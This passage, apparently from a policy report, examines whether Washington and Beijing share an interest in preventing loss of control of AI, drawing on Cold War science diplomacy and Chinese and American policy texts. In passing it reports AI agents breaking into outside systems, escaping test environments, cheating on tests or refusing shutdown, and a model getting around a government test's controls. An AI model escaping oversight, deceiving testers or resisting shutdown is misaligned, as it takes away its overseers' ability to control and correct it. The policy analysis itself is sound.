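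These results are a reason to doubt that weaker systems can reliably supervise stronger ones, but they don't establish the probability of losing control of the world. A company might use several safeguards at once, or might never let the capability gap grow so wide. A stronger system that won such a game might not want to escape at all. But a real system could have many chances to escape and might need only one. The estimate depends on assumptions about all of this, so two honest companies could easily arrive at 1% and 90%. A company that wanted to keep building could choose the assumptions that gave the lower figure.

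The name therefore overstates what the method can do at present. Physicists were reassured about ignition by a calculation that other people could check, and a weapons laboratory redid it in 1975 in response to a single mistaken letter. If AI companies had to publish their assumptions along with their estimates, outsiders could at least argue about those assumptions. But a Chinese official would still have to take much of an American company's estimate on trust, as would an American official reading a Chinese one.

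## When scientists have convinced rivals of a common danger

A Chinese official who can't check an American company's estimate of AI risk might still believe a Chinese scientist who has argued it through with the Americans. Some ideas about nuclear weapons crossed the Cold War divide this way. Scientists from both sides met abroad, then talked to their own leaders at home. It is much harder to establish how far they changed what those leaders did.

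### What gives experts influence

Peter Haas (1992) called such groups epistemic communities in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue about them. He defined one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests of whether a claim is valid, and a policy goal. Haas expected members to withdraw from the debate if the evidence undermined their account of the cause, whereas an interest group may keep campaigning.

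Haas argued that governments listen to experts most when they are uncertain, often after a crisis. Leaders may not know where their interests lie, and experts can tell them, for instance, who would gain and lose from a ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But Haas meant uncertainty about how the world works, which he distinguished from guesses about another government's intentions. Scientists have no special knowledge of those intentions, so they might persuade both Washington and Beijing that AI is dangerous and still leave each unsure whether the other would hold back.

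Experts can guide an uncertain government only if they broadly agree. Haas wrote that politics tends to decide the issue when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) collected further conditions from later research. Experts have more influence when they can reach the top decision-makers, have respected quantitative data and study natural rather than social systems. They have less when rival groups offer conflicting evidence or when changing the policy would cost a lot.

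Four earlier dangers met these conditions to very different degrees.

| Danger | Did the scientists agree? | Did they reach both leaderships? | Was the remedy cheap? | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defences, 1960s | Many did, after long argument | Probably | Yes, if the defences would not have worked | Limited them by treaty in 1972 |
| Ozone loss | On the chemistry, but not yet on the Antarctic hole | Yes | Yes | Agreed to cut the chemicals in 1987 |
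| Nuclear winter | On the effect, but not on its size | Yes | No | Cut their arsenals later, for disputed reasons |
| COVID-19 | On the danger, but not on the origin | Yes | No | Blamed each other and mostly acted alone |

### Pugwash and the missile treaty

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming warheads. Many American scientists came to think these defences would make war more likely. A rival's cheapest response would be to build more warheads. In a crisis, each side would have a reason to strike first, because its defences would then need to stop only the weapons that survived its attack.

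Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces this reasoning to a community of American experts. The US government used their ideas as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, partly through the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from East and West had met since 1957. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defensive sites, and the two governments later reduced the limit to one.

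The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in detail in his book *Unarmed Forces* that the scientists had influence. The Physics Today review of the book notes that officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs". In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani examined Evangelista's evidence step by step and found that it gets weaker the closer it comes to the Soviet leadership.

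There is strong evidence that the Americans changed some minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of their argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Soviet delegates had connections to Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders, but there is very little surviving evidence that the delegates appealed to them directly. Soviet officials did use the American argument in the negotiations, though they might have done so only because the Americans would understand it.

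This is the most famous success of its kind, yet Rani, a sympathetic researcher, thinks it about as likely as not that the scientists made the difference. Soviet advisers may have already concluded that missile defence wouldn't work, in which case the leaders gave up little and would have signed anyway. Or some of them may still have had hopes for it, in which case the scientists' warnings were crucial.

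The Soviet government watched its delegates closely, and one of them was a KGB agent. This may have helped, because reports on the meetings gave Soviet leaders another way to learn what the Americans thought. A delegate can pass an argument on to his government without being independent of it, although his independence matters a good deal when he claims to speak for science.

Soviet scientists had more direct access to their country's leader in the 1980s. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) describe how the scientists used it. All three took part, so they have an understandable interest in presenting the effort as a success. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests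 without waiting for the United States, but Ronald Reagan was not interested in joining him.

Scientists from the two countries then tried to answer the practical objection to a test ban, that nobody could tell whether the other side was cheating. American opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviet Union could shrink the seismic signal of an explosion 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavern. In July 1986 American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan to set up three monitoring stations around the main Soviet test site. The House of Representatives voted for a moratorium on most tests the next month, but the moratorium took six more years to win enough support in the Senate.

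In another experiment, a Soviet helicopter detected a nuclear warhead on a ship from 70 metres away. American negotiators had said that telling nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones would be impossible without intrusive inspections. Gorbachev and Reagan already knew that nuclear war would be terrible, so von Hippel and colleagues probably did more good by showing that some promises could be checked than by warning of the danger. Inspectors would also need ways to check promises about AI.

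### Ozone and the price of a remedy

The ozone layer is the most encouraging case for people who hope science can unite governments. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had established what caused the hole. They agreed to halve their use of these chemicals within about a decade and later decided to stop using them.

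So governments can act on incomplete science, but in this case they were giving up something replaceable. DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to sell substitutes, and the American government estimated that the benefits would far exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. This matches the last row of the earlier worked example, where a state does best to hold back whatever its rival does. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore both sign without first finding a way to trust each other.

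The treaty also made it easier for reluctant countries to join. It let the Soviet Union finish factories already in its economic plan. China joined in 1991, after richer countries agreed to help poorer ones pay for the change. It would be hard to win over a government this way if it saw frontier AI as the source of its future power, because no substitute offers the same advantage.

### Nuclear winter and the lessons each side drew

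In 1983 American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and cause harvests to fail around the world. The attacker would then starve along with its victim, even if nobody retaliated. Soviet scientists took part by satellite link in the conference that presented the findings. They also did their own work, including a 1983 study by Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov at the Soviet Academy's computing centre and a 1984 report for a committee that Velikhov had founded, both cited in Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*.

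The two countries' results were less independent than they looked, because Aleksandrov had adapted an American climate model. Better models soon predicted milder cooling, and by 1986 two American climate scientists argued that the worst global consequences were very unlikely. More recent studies have again found severe effects on food supplies. The basic mechanism was not refuted, but the dispute over how much cooling it would cause gave governments a reason to wait.

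Reagan and Gorbachev both knew about the theory of nuclear winter. Reagan mentioned it in a 1985 interview, comparing it to the effects of volcanic eruptions. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the American and Russian models had been "a great stimulus" to act. But he was recalling events from many years earlier, when he was also dealing with an expensive arms race, a weak economy and the Chernobyl disaster. In 1984, American intelligence analysts had suspected that Moscow was using the theory as propaganda.

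The Pentagon told Congress in March 1985 that a nuclear winter was possible, but that this supported its existing policies, including Reagan's planned missile shield. An official could accept the science and conclude that the country should invest more in preventing or defeating an attack. Likewise, a government that believed AI could escape human control might decide to build it safely before its rivals built it.

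### COVID-19 and the search for someone to blame

Early in 2020, scientists did a great deal to describe a common threat. Chinese researchers released the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January, and laboratories around the world used it to design tests and vaccines. American experts joined a World Health Organization mission to China in February. The Chinese and American governments soon knew that the virus was dangerous and crossed borders.

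Yet relations got worse. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested in March that the American army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Donald Trump began calling it "the Chinese virus". In July the United States gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 66% in March to 73% that summer, according to the Pew Research Center.

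Two obstacles would have remained even with better virology. The pandemic had started in one of the two countries, so investigating its origin also meant asking who was to blame. And each government thought it could do a lot to protect its own people, China mainly with lockdowns and closed borders and the United States mainly with vaccines. An AI accident could create the same quarrel over blame. It might also bring governments together if they saw no way to protect themselves alone, but people would have to be convinced of this before the accident became a political fight.

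### Whether experts win only when it is easy

A realist can explain all these cases by governments' interests. On this reading, governments signed the ozone treaty because it was cheap, and the missile treaty because they wanted an agreement and the defences may have been useless. They cut their nuclear arsenals when the Cold War was ending anyway. The scientists lost when the stakes were high and interests diverged, as when Reagan rejected the test moratorium.

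Haas concedes much of this. Summarizing a study of the post-war economic settlement, he writes that experts could shape policy only in areas "removed from the political whirl", and that the world's distribution of power still limited what they achieved. Cross reports a sharper criticism by Ronald Krebs, who asked whether experts might simply reflect their own countries' cultures and strategic interests. An agreement between a Chinese and an American scientist may also not reflect their governments' real positions.

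The best answer to the realist is that interests depend on facts. A government doesn't know that it would give up little by accepting a ban until somebody has worked out what it would lose, and a missile shield looks worth building until somebody explains how the enemy will respond. On Evangelista's account, Soviet leaders changed their minds about what was good for the Soviet Union. People who argue that rival powers share an interest in keeping control of AI need to change leaders' minds in the same way.

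We can't know what would have happened in the 1960s without Pugwash, so the cases can't settle the dispute. They are also a biased sample, because researchers write more often about meetings that came before a treaty than about the many that produced nothing. They do fit the modest claim that scientists can tip a decision when leaders already have some reason to make it. None is a clear case of scientists persuading a great power to make a large sacrifice that might have strengthened its main rival.

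### The AI scientists' meetings and reports

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest thing AI has to Pugwash. They began in Britain in October 2023 and have brought leading Chinese and Western researchers together several times since. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, which should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks, or deceive their makers about any of this. Signatories of the dialogues' statements have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

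These lists meet Haas's requirement of a common policy goal, but a red line needs a test that both sides accept. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 came close to the red line on cyberattacks, but no treaty required any government to respond.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, comes closer to a shared statement of the science. Bengio led it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It finds only early signs of the abilities that loss of control would require, and reports that experts disagree greatly about how likely that outcome is. China supported the report, but the United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to.

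The United Nations has also set up a scientific panel of 40 experts. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint its members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel may describe the danger but not recommend policies such as restraint, and its mandate excludes military AI. American and Chinese experts sit on it, but it will have trouble persuading the US government, which voted against appointing it.

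### Four scientists on Capitol Hill

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the US Capitol with two researchers based in North America, Max Tegmark and David Krueger. Two researchers in China joined by video: Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* shows how much the four agreed on and where they differed.

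Sanders asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Zeng largely sided with Hinton. He said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough, and no practical way to do it. He added that he, Xue and Tegmark had all signed a statement calling for a halt to its development. Xue said that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Health officials said almost the same thing during the pandemic, but it did little to stop governments from competing for vaccines.

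Krueger and Zeng agreed less about the causes of the danger. Krueger compared superintelligence to "summoning an alien species", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, and thought that companies might build it within five years. Zeng described AI as a mirror that learns human vices from human data. He worried that people could cause a catastrophe by misunderstanding today's systems, long before superintelligence. He also told Krueger that he respectfully disagreed about the future, because a better-designed superintelligence might be highly altruistic.

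Someone who shares Krueger's view would want to stop, while someone who shares Zeng's might want to keep researching until the design is right. Zeng also called for a halt, so this difference doesn't prevent agreement on one, but the two could disagree about when it should end. Zeng's claim that mathematics rules out a completely safe AI is also weaker than it sounds. The theorems of Gödel and Turing show that no general method can answer every question about the safety of every program, but they leave open whether a particular system can be proved safe.

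Xue was more cautious about remedies. He proposed joint work on safety standards and technology. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) gives a version of his answers that also includes protocols for emergencies. He gave three reasons why international efforts had so far fallen short: people can't foresee the risks, technology changes faster than rules do, and geopolitics divides the main AI powers. The first is the kind of uncertainty that Haas thought would make governments turn to experts, but here the experts are uncertain too.

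The event also showed how little access these scientists had. Most of the audience were congressional staff and progressive activists. Before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and a *Washington Post* editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists could sit down with each other.

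Scientists' access to politicians improved somewhat over the year. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Hinton, Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra would brief senators of both parties at a closed meeting on 16 September. In China, Xue and Zeng have worked together on the committee that drew up the country's principles for governing AI. But advising on domestic rules carries less influence than Velikhov had with Gorbachev, and no AI scientist is known to have that kind of influence in either capital.

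### Warnings from inside the companies

Some people who build AI systems have joined the warnings. Employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and in September 2026 Hinton and Bengio published a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Insiders see new systems months before the public does and usually have money at stake in the companies' success, so their warnings are harder to dismiss as ignorance or hostility to technology.

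An official in Beijing could still ask why people who think the danger is so great keep building AI. He might also suspect a company of wanting rules that its smaller competitors couldn't afford, or a pause that began while American laboratories were ahead. Haas's test is useful here because a warning is more convincing if the people issuing it say what evidence would make them withdraw it, and outsiders can look for that evidence themselves.

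### How far the experts disagree

Roussel and colleagues used a large survey of AI researchers from late 2023 for their model. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 5% to 10% when the question mentioned people's inability to control AI. A more specific event can't be more likely than the general one that includes it, so many respondents were evidently giving a rough impression rather than the result of a calculation. About two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

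In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists in AI risk and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, spent months debating the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists' median estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but the two groups barely moved towards each other. Each had heard the other's case, so more information and more civil debate may not close the gap.

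Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, found two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the claim that almost any aim gives a system reason to resist being switched off, and it is central to the argument about loss of control. By Haas's standard, AI researchers in general are a profession, and the epistemic community is a smaller group within it.

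This range of opinion is wide enough to change what a government should do. In the worked example, a government would race against a restrained rival only if it put the risk of extinction below about 1%. It would therefore race if it accepted the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and hold back if it accepted the specialists' 3%, and it could cite serious people in support of either choice. The comparison is rough, because the forecasts cover the rest of the century and don't assume that one state races alone.

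Experts seem to be divided within each country rather than between the two. Hinton's worries about superintelligence are closer to Zeng's than to those of many American engineers. Some scientists in the United States and China already share an assessment, but neither government has to choose them as advisers. Each government must also guess which experts the other has listened to. Jake Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser, makes a related comparison with the Cold War in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He points out that with nuclear weapons "you basically knew what you were dealing with", whereas some people expect AI to spread over decades and others expect superintelligence within a few years. He values unofficial talks but thinks they can't replace official ones.

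Scientists can take some useful steps without agreeing on how likely the danger is. The American arms controllers Adler studied belonged to several factions that agreed on enough to oppose their rivals. A scientist who puts the danger at 1% and another who puts it at 20% could both help write the semi-official list of warning signs that Wong proposes, or report a model that tried to deceive its testers. These measures cost little, as the ozone treaty did. Slowing the most advanced laboratories would cost a great deal, and a government asked to do that would want to know which scientist was right.

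## What Washington, Beijing and their publics say the danger is

Both governments talk a good deal about the dangers of AI, but they often mean dangers other than losing control of it. Official texts use "AI risk" for at least three things: a system that escapes human control, hostile use of AI by somebody else, and harm to the ruling party or to the country's place in the world. A government that fears losing control has a reason to restrain its own laboratories as well as its rival's. If it fears only the other two, it may want to restrain its rival and speed up its own development.

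### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026, eleven days before the summit in Washington, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article about AI in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. The Los Angeles Times described it as a warning that "runaway AI capabilities could threaten Communist Party control", and an American official told the newspaper that it reflected private thinking in Xi's government. If that description were right, the article would be some of the best evidence that Beijing fears loss of control.

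But Chen's text is mostly about other things. *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, an article in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, Lianhe Zaobao, quotes it at length. Chen lists six risks, which the table sorts by kind.

| Chen's heading | What he describes | Kind of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | "Hostile forces" spread rumours with deepfakes and automated accounts | Hostile use, harm to the regime |
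| Cyberattacks | Models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber make it cheap to find and exploit software flaws | Hostile use |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies gather data with AI, and Chinese users type secrets into foreign models | Hostile use, carelessness |
| Monopoly | Some countries hold others back with export controls, standards and closed models | Harm to national position |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, tampered data, and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible | Malfunction, weak regulation |
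| Warfare | Whoever has the better algorithms gains the initiative on the battlefield | Hostile use, harm to national position |

None of the six is an AI system that people can no longer direct or shut down. The fifth comes closest, but in his own text Chen describes it as bias, misuse of personal data and laws that lag behind the technology. He also mentions flaws in popular AI agents nicknamed "lobsters", but there he worries that an outsider could take over a user's device.

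Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, points out that Chen's article doesn't mention human extinction. It also ignores the calls by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, according to *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Chen wants China to have more AI under tighter supervision. His remedies include firmer Party leadership, better monitoring, more research on chips and core software, and faster construction of computing infrastructure.

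The article shows that a powerful official regards AI as a threat to the Party. For example, Kyle Chan of Brookings says in a New York Times report, which Infobae published in Spanish, that a fake video of Xi announcing something he never said could cause chaos. That danger is misuse, because somebody would have to make and spread the video. The article therefore lends little support to the idea that Beijing fears runaway AI as a threat to its rule. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the Times that Beijing was approaching talks on AI safety as a rival and would not trade away political security for an agreement.

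### Loss of control in Chinese speeches and frameworks

Other Chinese statements are better evidence of what Beijing believes. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Chan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi had also named technological loss of control as a risk, and that the subject was appearing more often in official speeches and documents.

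The most detailed statements are in China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, guided by the internet regulator, has published every September since 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) reproduces the committee's English text of the first version. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) notes that the first version already covered AI that becomes autonomous and tries to seize control from people. In the committee's scenario, a future system might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power.

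In the 2025 version, the system makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it does these things. The committee also added "preventing loss of control" to its governing principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, took this version as a sign of growing concern about both loss of control and abuse of models that anyone can download. In a commentary on the regulator's website, which China Daily reported, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, which are quite different aims.

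The 2026 version came out on 14 September, the day after Chen's article. Xinhua's official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), announces an updated list of risks and safeguards. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that the framework also warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, which sounds much like the recursive self-improvement that worries American researchers.

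The Korean column *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, in OhmyNews, describes the new text in more detail. The text discusses models that cheated on tests or refused to shut down, but also information that threatens the state's ideology. It counts supply problems caused by other countries' export controls among the risks inherent in AI. A Chinese negotiator could therefore present access to American chips as a safety measure. An American who wanted to discuss loss of control would find it in the same document as a demand that Washington has refused for years.

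These frameworks are guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the regulator has not rushed to issue new binding laws and uses the yearly updates to keep its influence. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state broadcaster CNR, describes the latest version mostly as a matter of testing, compliance and dividing up responsibility. A government would not normally respond in these ways to a threat it thought might soon end the country.

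China has gone further on AI agents. In May 2026 three government bodies issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* adds that China is drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, called for particular vigilance against advanced models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done this in July. Chinese models can do it too. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British government test.

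China's government has named loss of control as a danger in its own documents for two years and has begun to regulate a mild form of it. Each country can work on that form by itself, and the guidelines do not require any Chinese laboratory to stop making its models more capable.

### What "fearmongering" meant

China's Foreign Ministry has publicly warned about losing control of AI, though it also accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in the week of Chen's article. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying on 15 September that governments should strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

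The two positions are easier to reconcile given that the ministry was answering Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for a slower pace but also supported limits on chip sales that would widen America's lead over China. *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War manual", according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). Even an official who fully believed in the danger of losing control of AI could have objected to Amodei's terms, because China would have had to accept a permanent disadvantage for the sake of safety.

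Guo's more accommodating statement also served Chinese interests. He wanted the United Nations to lead AI governance, and China has more support there on this subject than the United States does. He conceded nothing by saying that no country can manage alone, though the remark matches the fourth premise of the shared-interest argument almost word for word.

### One Chinese word for two problems

The United States and China may sincerely agree and still misunderstand each other. The Chinese analyst Liu Chong has proposed that they develop a common vocabulary for dangerous autonomy and AI incidents. The Chinese term for "loss of control", *shikong*, shows why they may need one.

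*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition in Chinese writing of "loss of control" as applied to AI. In ordinary Chinese, the term can mean that something no longer works according to the rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer operate and manage it. A customer-service program that starts insulting customers fits the first meaning, while a system that keeps running after its developers have tried to shut it down fits the second. Only the second case would necessarily count as loss of control in the sense that the shared-interest argument depends on.

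Suppose a Chinese official reports a case of *shikong* through the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September. An American official might overreact if they pictured the second kind, or ignore a real emergency if they had already seen a dozen reports of the first kind. A rating on a graded scale, such as the one Stix and colleagues use, would give the American official much more information than the word alone.

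Some work on a common vocabulary has already been done. Tsinghua CISS and Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three glossaries. A common vocabulary would be easy to agree on because it would be useful even to governments that had no intention of slowing down. For the same reason, agreement on one would be weak evidence of how much either government fears losing control of AI.

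### Trump, his officials and Congress

Donald Trump has been much blunter than Xi. In posts in mid-September 2026 he called the growing worry about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only protection people needed from runaway AI was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* reports that he said the dangers Amodei described "won't happen".

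Taken literally, these statements contradict the first premise, that loss of control is possible and grave. They also rule out the possibility that both sides could lose the race. But Trump was arguing with American opponents of data centres and regulation as much as with anyone who had studied the risk. He had also already agreed with Xi in the spring to start talks on AI safety.

His administration was less united than his posts suggest. According to the Los Angeles Times, the most advanced models had alarmed some officials, and over the summer the administration came to support a loose federal framework for releasing them. Officials still disagreed about whether to negotiate with China at all, and senior ones doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. This doubt concerns the fifth premise. An official who holds it can still take the danger very seriously and, unlike someone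 who thinks the danger is a hoax, would respond to better inspection methods.

Members of Congress have stated the danger more directly. Rep. Lieu's office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), posted in August, argues that AI models become better at escaping their controls as they become more capable, and cites the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins as examples. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest, with his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Both proposals address systems that people cannot stop, and both would apply to American companies. However, one article and one bill don't show what other members believe, and Beijing negotiates with the president rather than with Congress.

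### A comparison of 44 documents

Speeches are easy to quote selectively. To try to avoid this, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025)

 analyzed 44 documents line by line in their original languages for *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. The 30 Chinese and 14 American documents included laws, policies, standards and papers from AI companies. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its own people. They tagged 430 passages by the risk or remedy discussed. Two researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled any differences by discussion.

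| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Poor reliability, too little information for users |
| Moderate | Bias, weak robustness, systems nobody can explain, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

Loss of control shares the "dangerous capabilities" row with help for people who want to make biological weapons or malware. Within that group, Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about systems that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human control, but far more discussion of this in the American documents. The strong agreement was therefore about ordinary product quality, so the study's finding of broad common ground is little evidence of agreement about loss of control.

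The comparison is also out of date on both sides. The team collected its documents in April 2024, five months before China's first safety framework put a loss-of-control scenario into an official text. Most of the American passages came from the executive branch, especially from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. His vice-president, JD Vance, said soon afterwards that the future of AI "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". A repeat of the study using documents from 2026 might well show the Chinese government discussing loss of control more than the American one does.

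Official wording can change quickly in China as well. One of the Chinese safety standards in the study mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left this out. It is hard to know whether the drafters had stopped worrying about such weapons or thought the standard was the wrong place to address them.

### What the two publics told pollsters

In polls from 2023 and 2025, most Americans said they would accept slower AI development. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up, while 86% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. When Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

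A Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 comes closest to the subject of loss of control. In it, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for a ban, and an answer that combines "not yet" with "never" will attract more people than either would alone. Few people would reject "proven safe" as a condition, either. Still, only 5% wanted fast development without regulation, and a biased question is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

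Chinese people seem much more optimistic about AI than Americans. When Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in spring 2024, 83% of respondents in China said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. But Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and wealthy than the country's population as a whole, and people may hesitate to criticize a technology that the state promotes. The question also isn't a good measure of belief in loss of control, because someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear what its successors might do.

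None of these questions covers what people would want their government to do if the rival country held back, or if it didn't. Some Americans who want to slow down might change their minds if they heard that China would carry on, and some who support racing might be happy to stop if China did. A useful poll would put both cases to people in both countries, in the same words. It should also be a new poll, because all four of these came before the break-ins of 2026.

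Public opinion would also have to influence policymakers. American voters can punish a president for a disaster, but many care more about prices or immigration than about AI. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but they watch for public anger that might spread. Such anger is more likely to follow job losses or a scandal than a warning about superintelligence.

### How to tell belief from bargaining

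A government that calls AI dangerous may be sincere, or it may be taking an opening position in negotiations or trying to embarrass the other side. Claims that AI is safe may also be either sincere or strategic. As the earlier example with unequal beliefs showed, a frightened government has reason to hide its fear from a rival that might exploit it, so even Trump's "won't happen" doesn't prove what his administration believes.

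It helps to ask how often a government would say the same thing without believing it. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a government does or does not fear loss of control. A government that is afraid would call for human control of AI 90% of the time, and one that isn't would do so 70% of the time, because the phrase sounds responsible and commits it to nothing. Hearing the phrase then raises the observer's estimate only from 50% to 56%. But if a frightened government would put limits on its own leading laboratory 30% of the time and an unworried one only 3%, seeing those limits would raise the estimate to 91%. If no limits appeared, the estimate would fall to just 42%, since a frightened government often races anyway. (All of these percentages are invented.)

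By this standard, the Chinese frameworks are better evidence of fear than the speeches. The committee described its loss-of-control scenario in 2024, well before American agents broke into anybody's systems and before the scenario was of much use against Washington. It was writing partly for Chinese developers, who would have to follow any resulting rules. The section on export controls is much weaker evidence, because China would complain about those controls whether or not it believed they made AI more dangerous.

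Chen's article is probably a fair guide to what his ministry worries about, since it doesn't look like a bid for Western sympathy. But the ministry's job is to look for foreign threats, so he might have written something similar about any new technology. Specialists elsewhere in the government may rank the dangers differently. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing and Singapore, thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently.

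Statements would be most convincing if they hurt the speaker. A full account from Beijing of how a Chinese model had escaped its developers' control would embarrass a national champion and give American critics something to quote. If Trump told an American company to hold back a model because people might lose control of it, he would have to explain to his supporters why he had stopped calling the danger a hoax.

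## The belief that one country can solve alignment alone

A government can fear losing control of AI and still see no need for an agreement with its rival if it expects to solve the problem itself. If it is right, the fourth premise of the shared-interest argument, that no state can remove the danger alone, is false. Staying ahead would then be a safety policy as well as a bid for power, because the leader could use part of its lead to work carefully and then use the resulting AI to protect itself from less careful rivals.

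### The case for a safe lead

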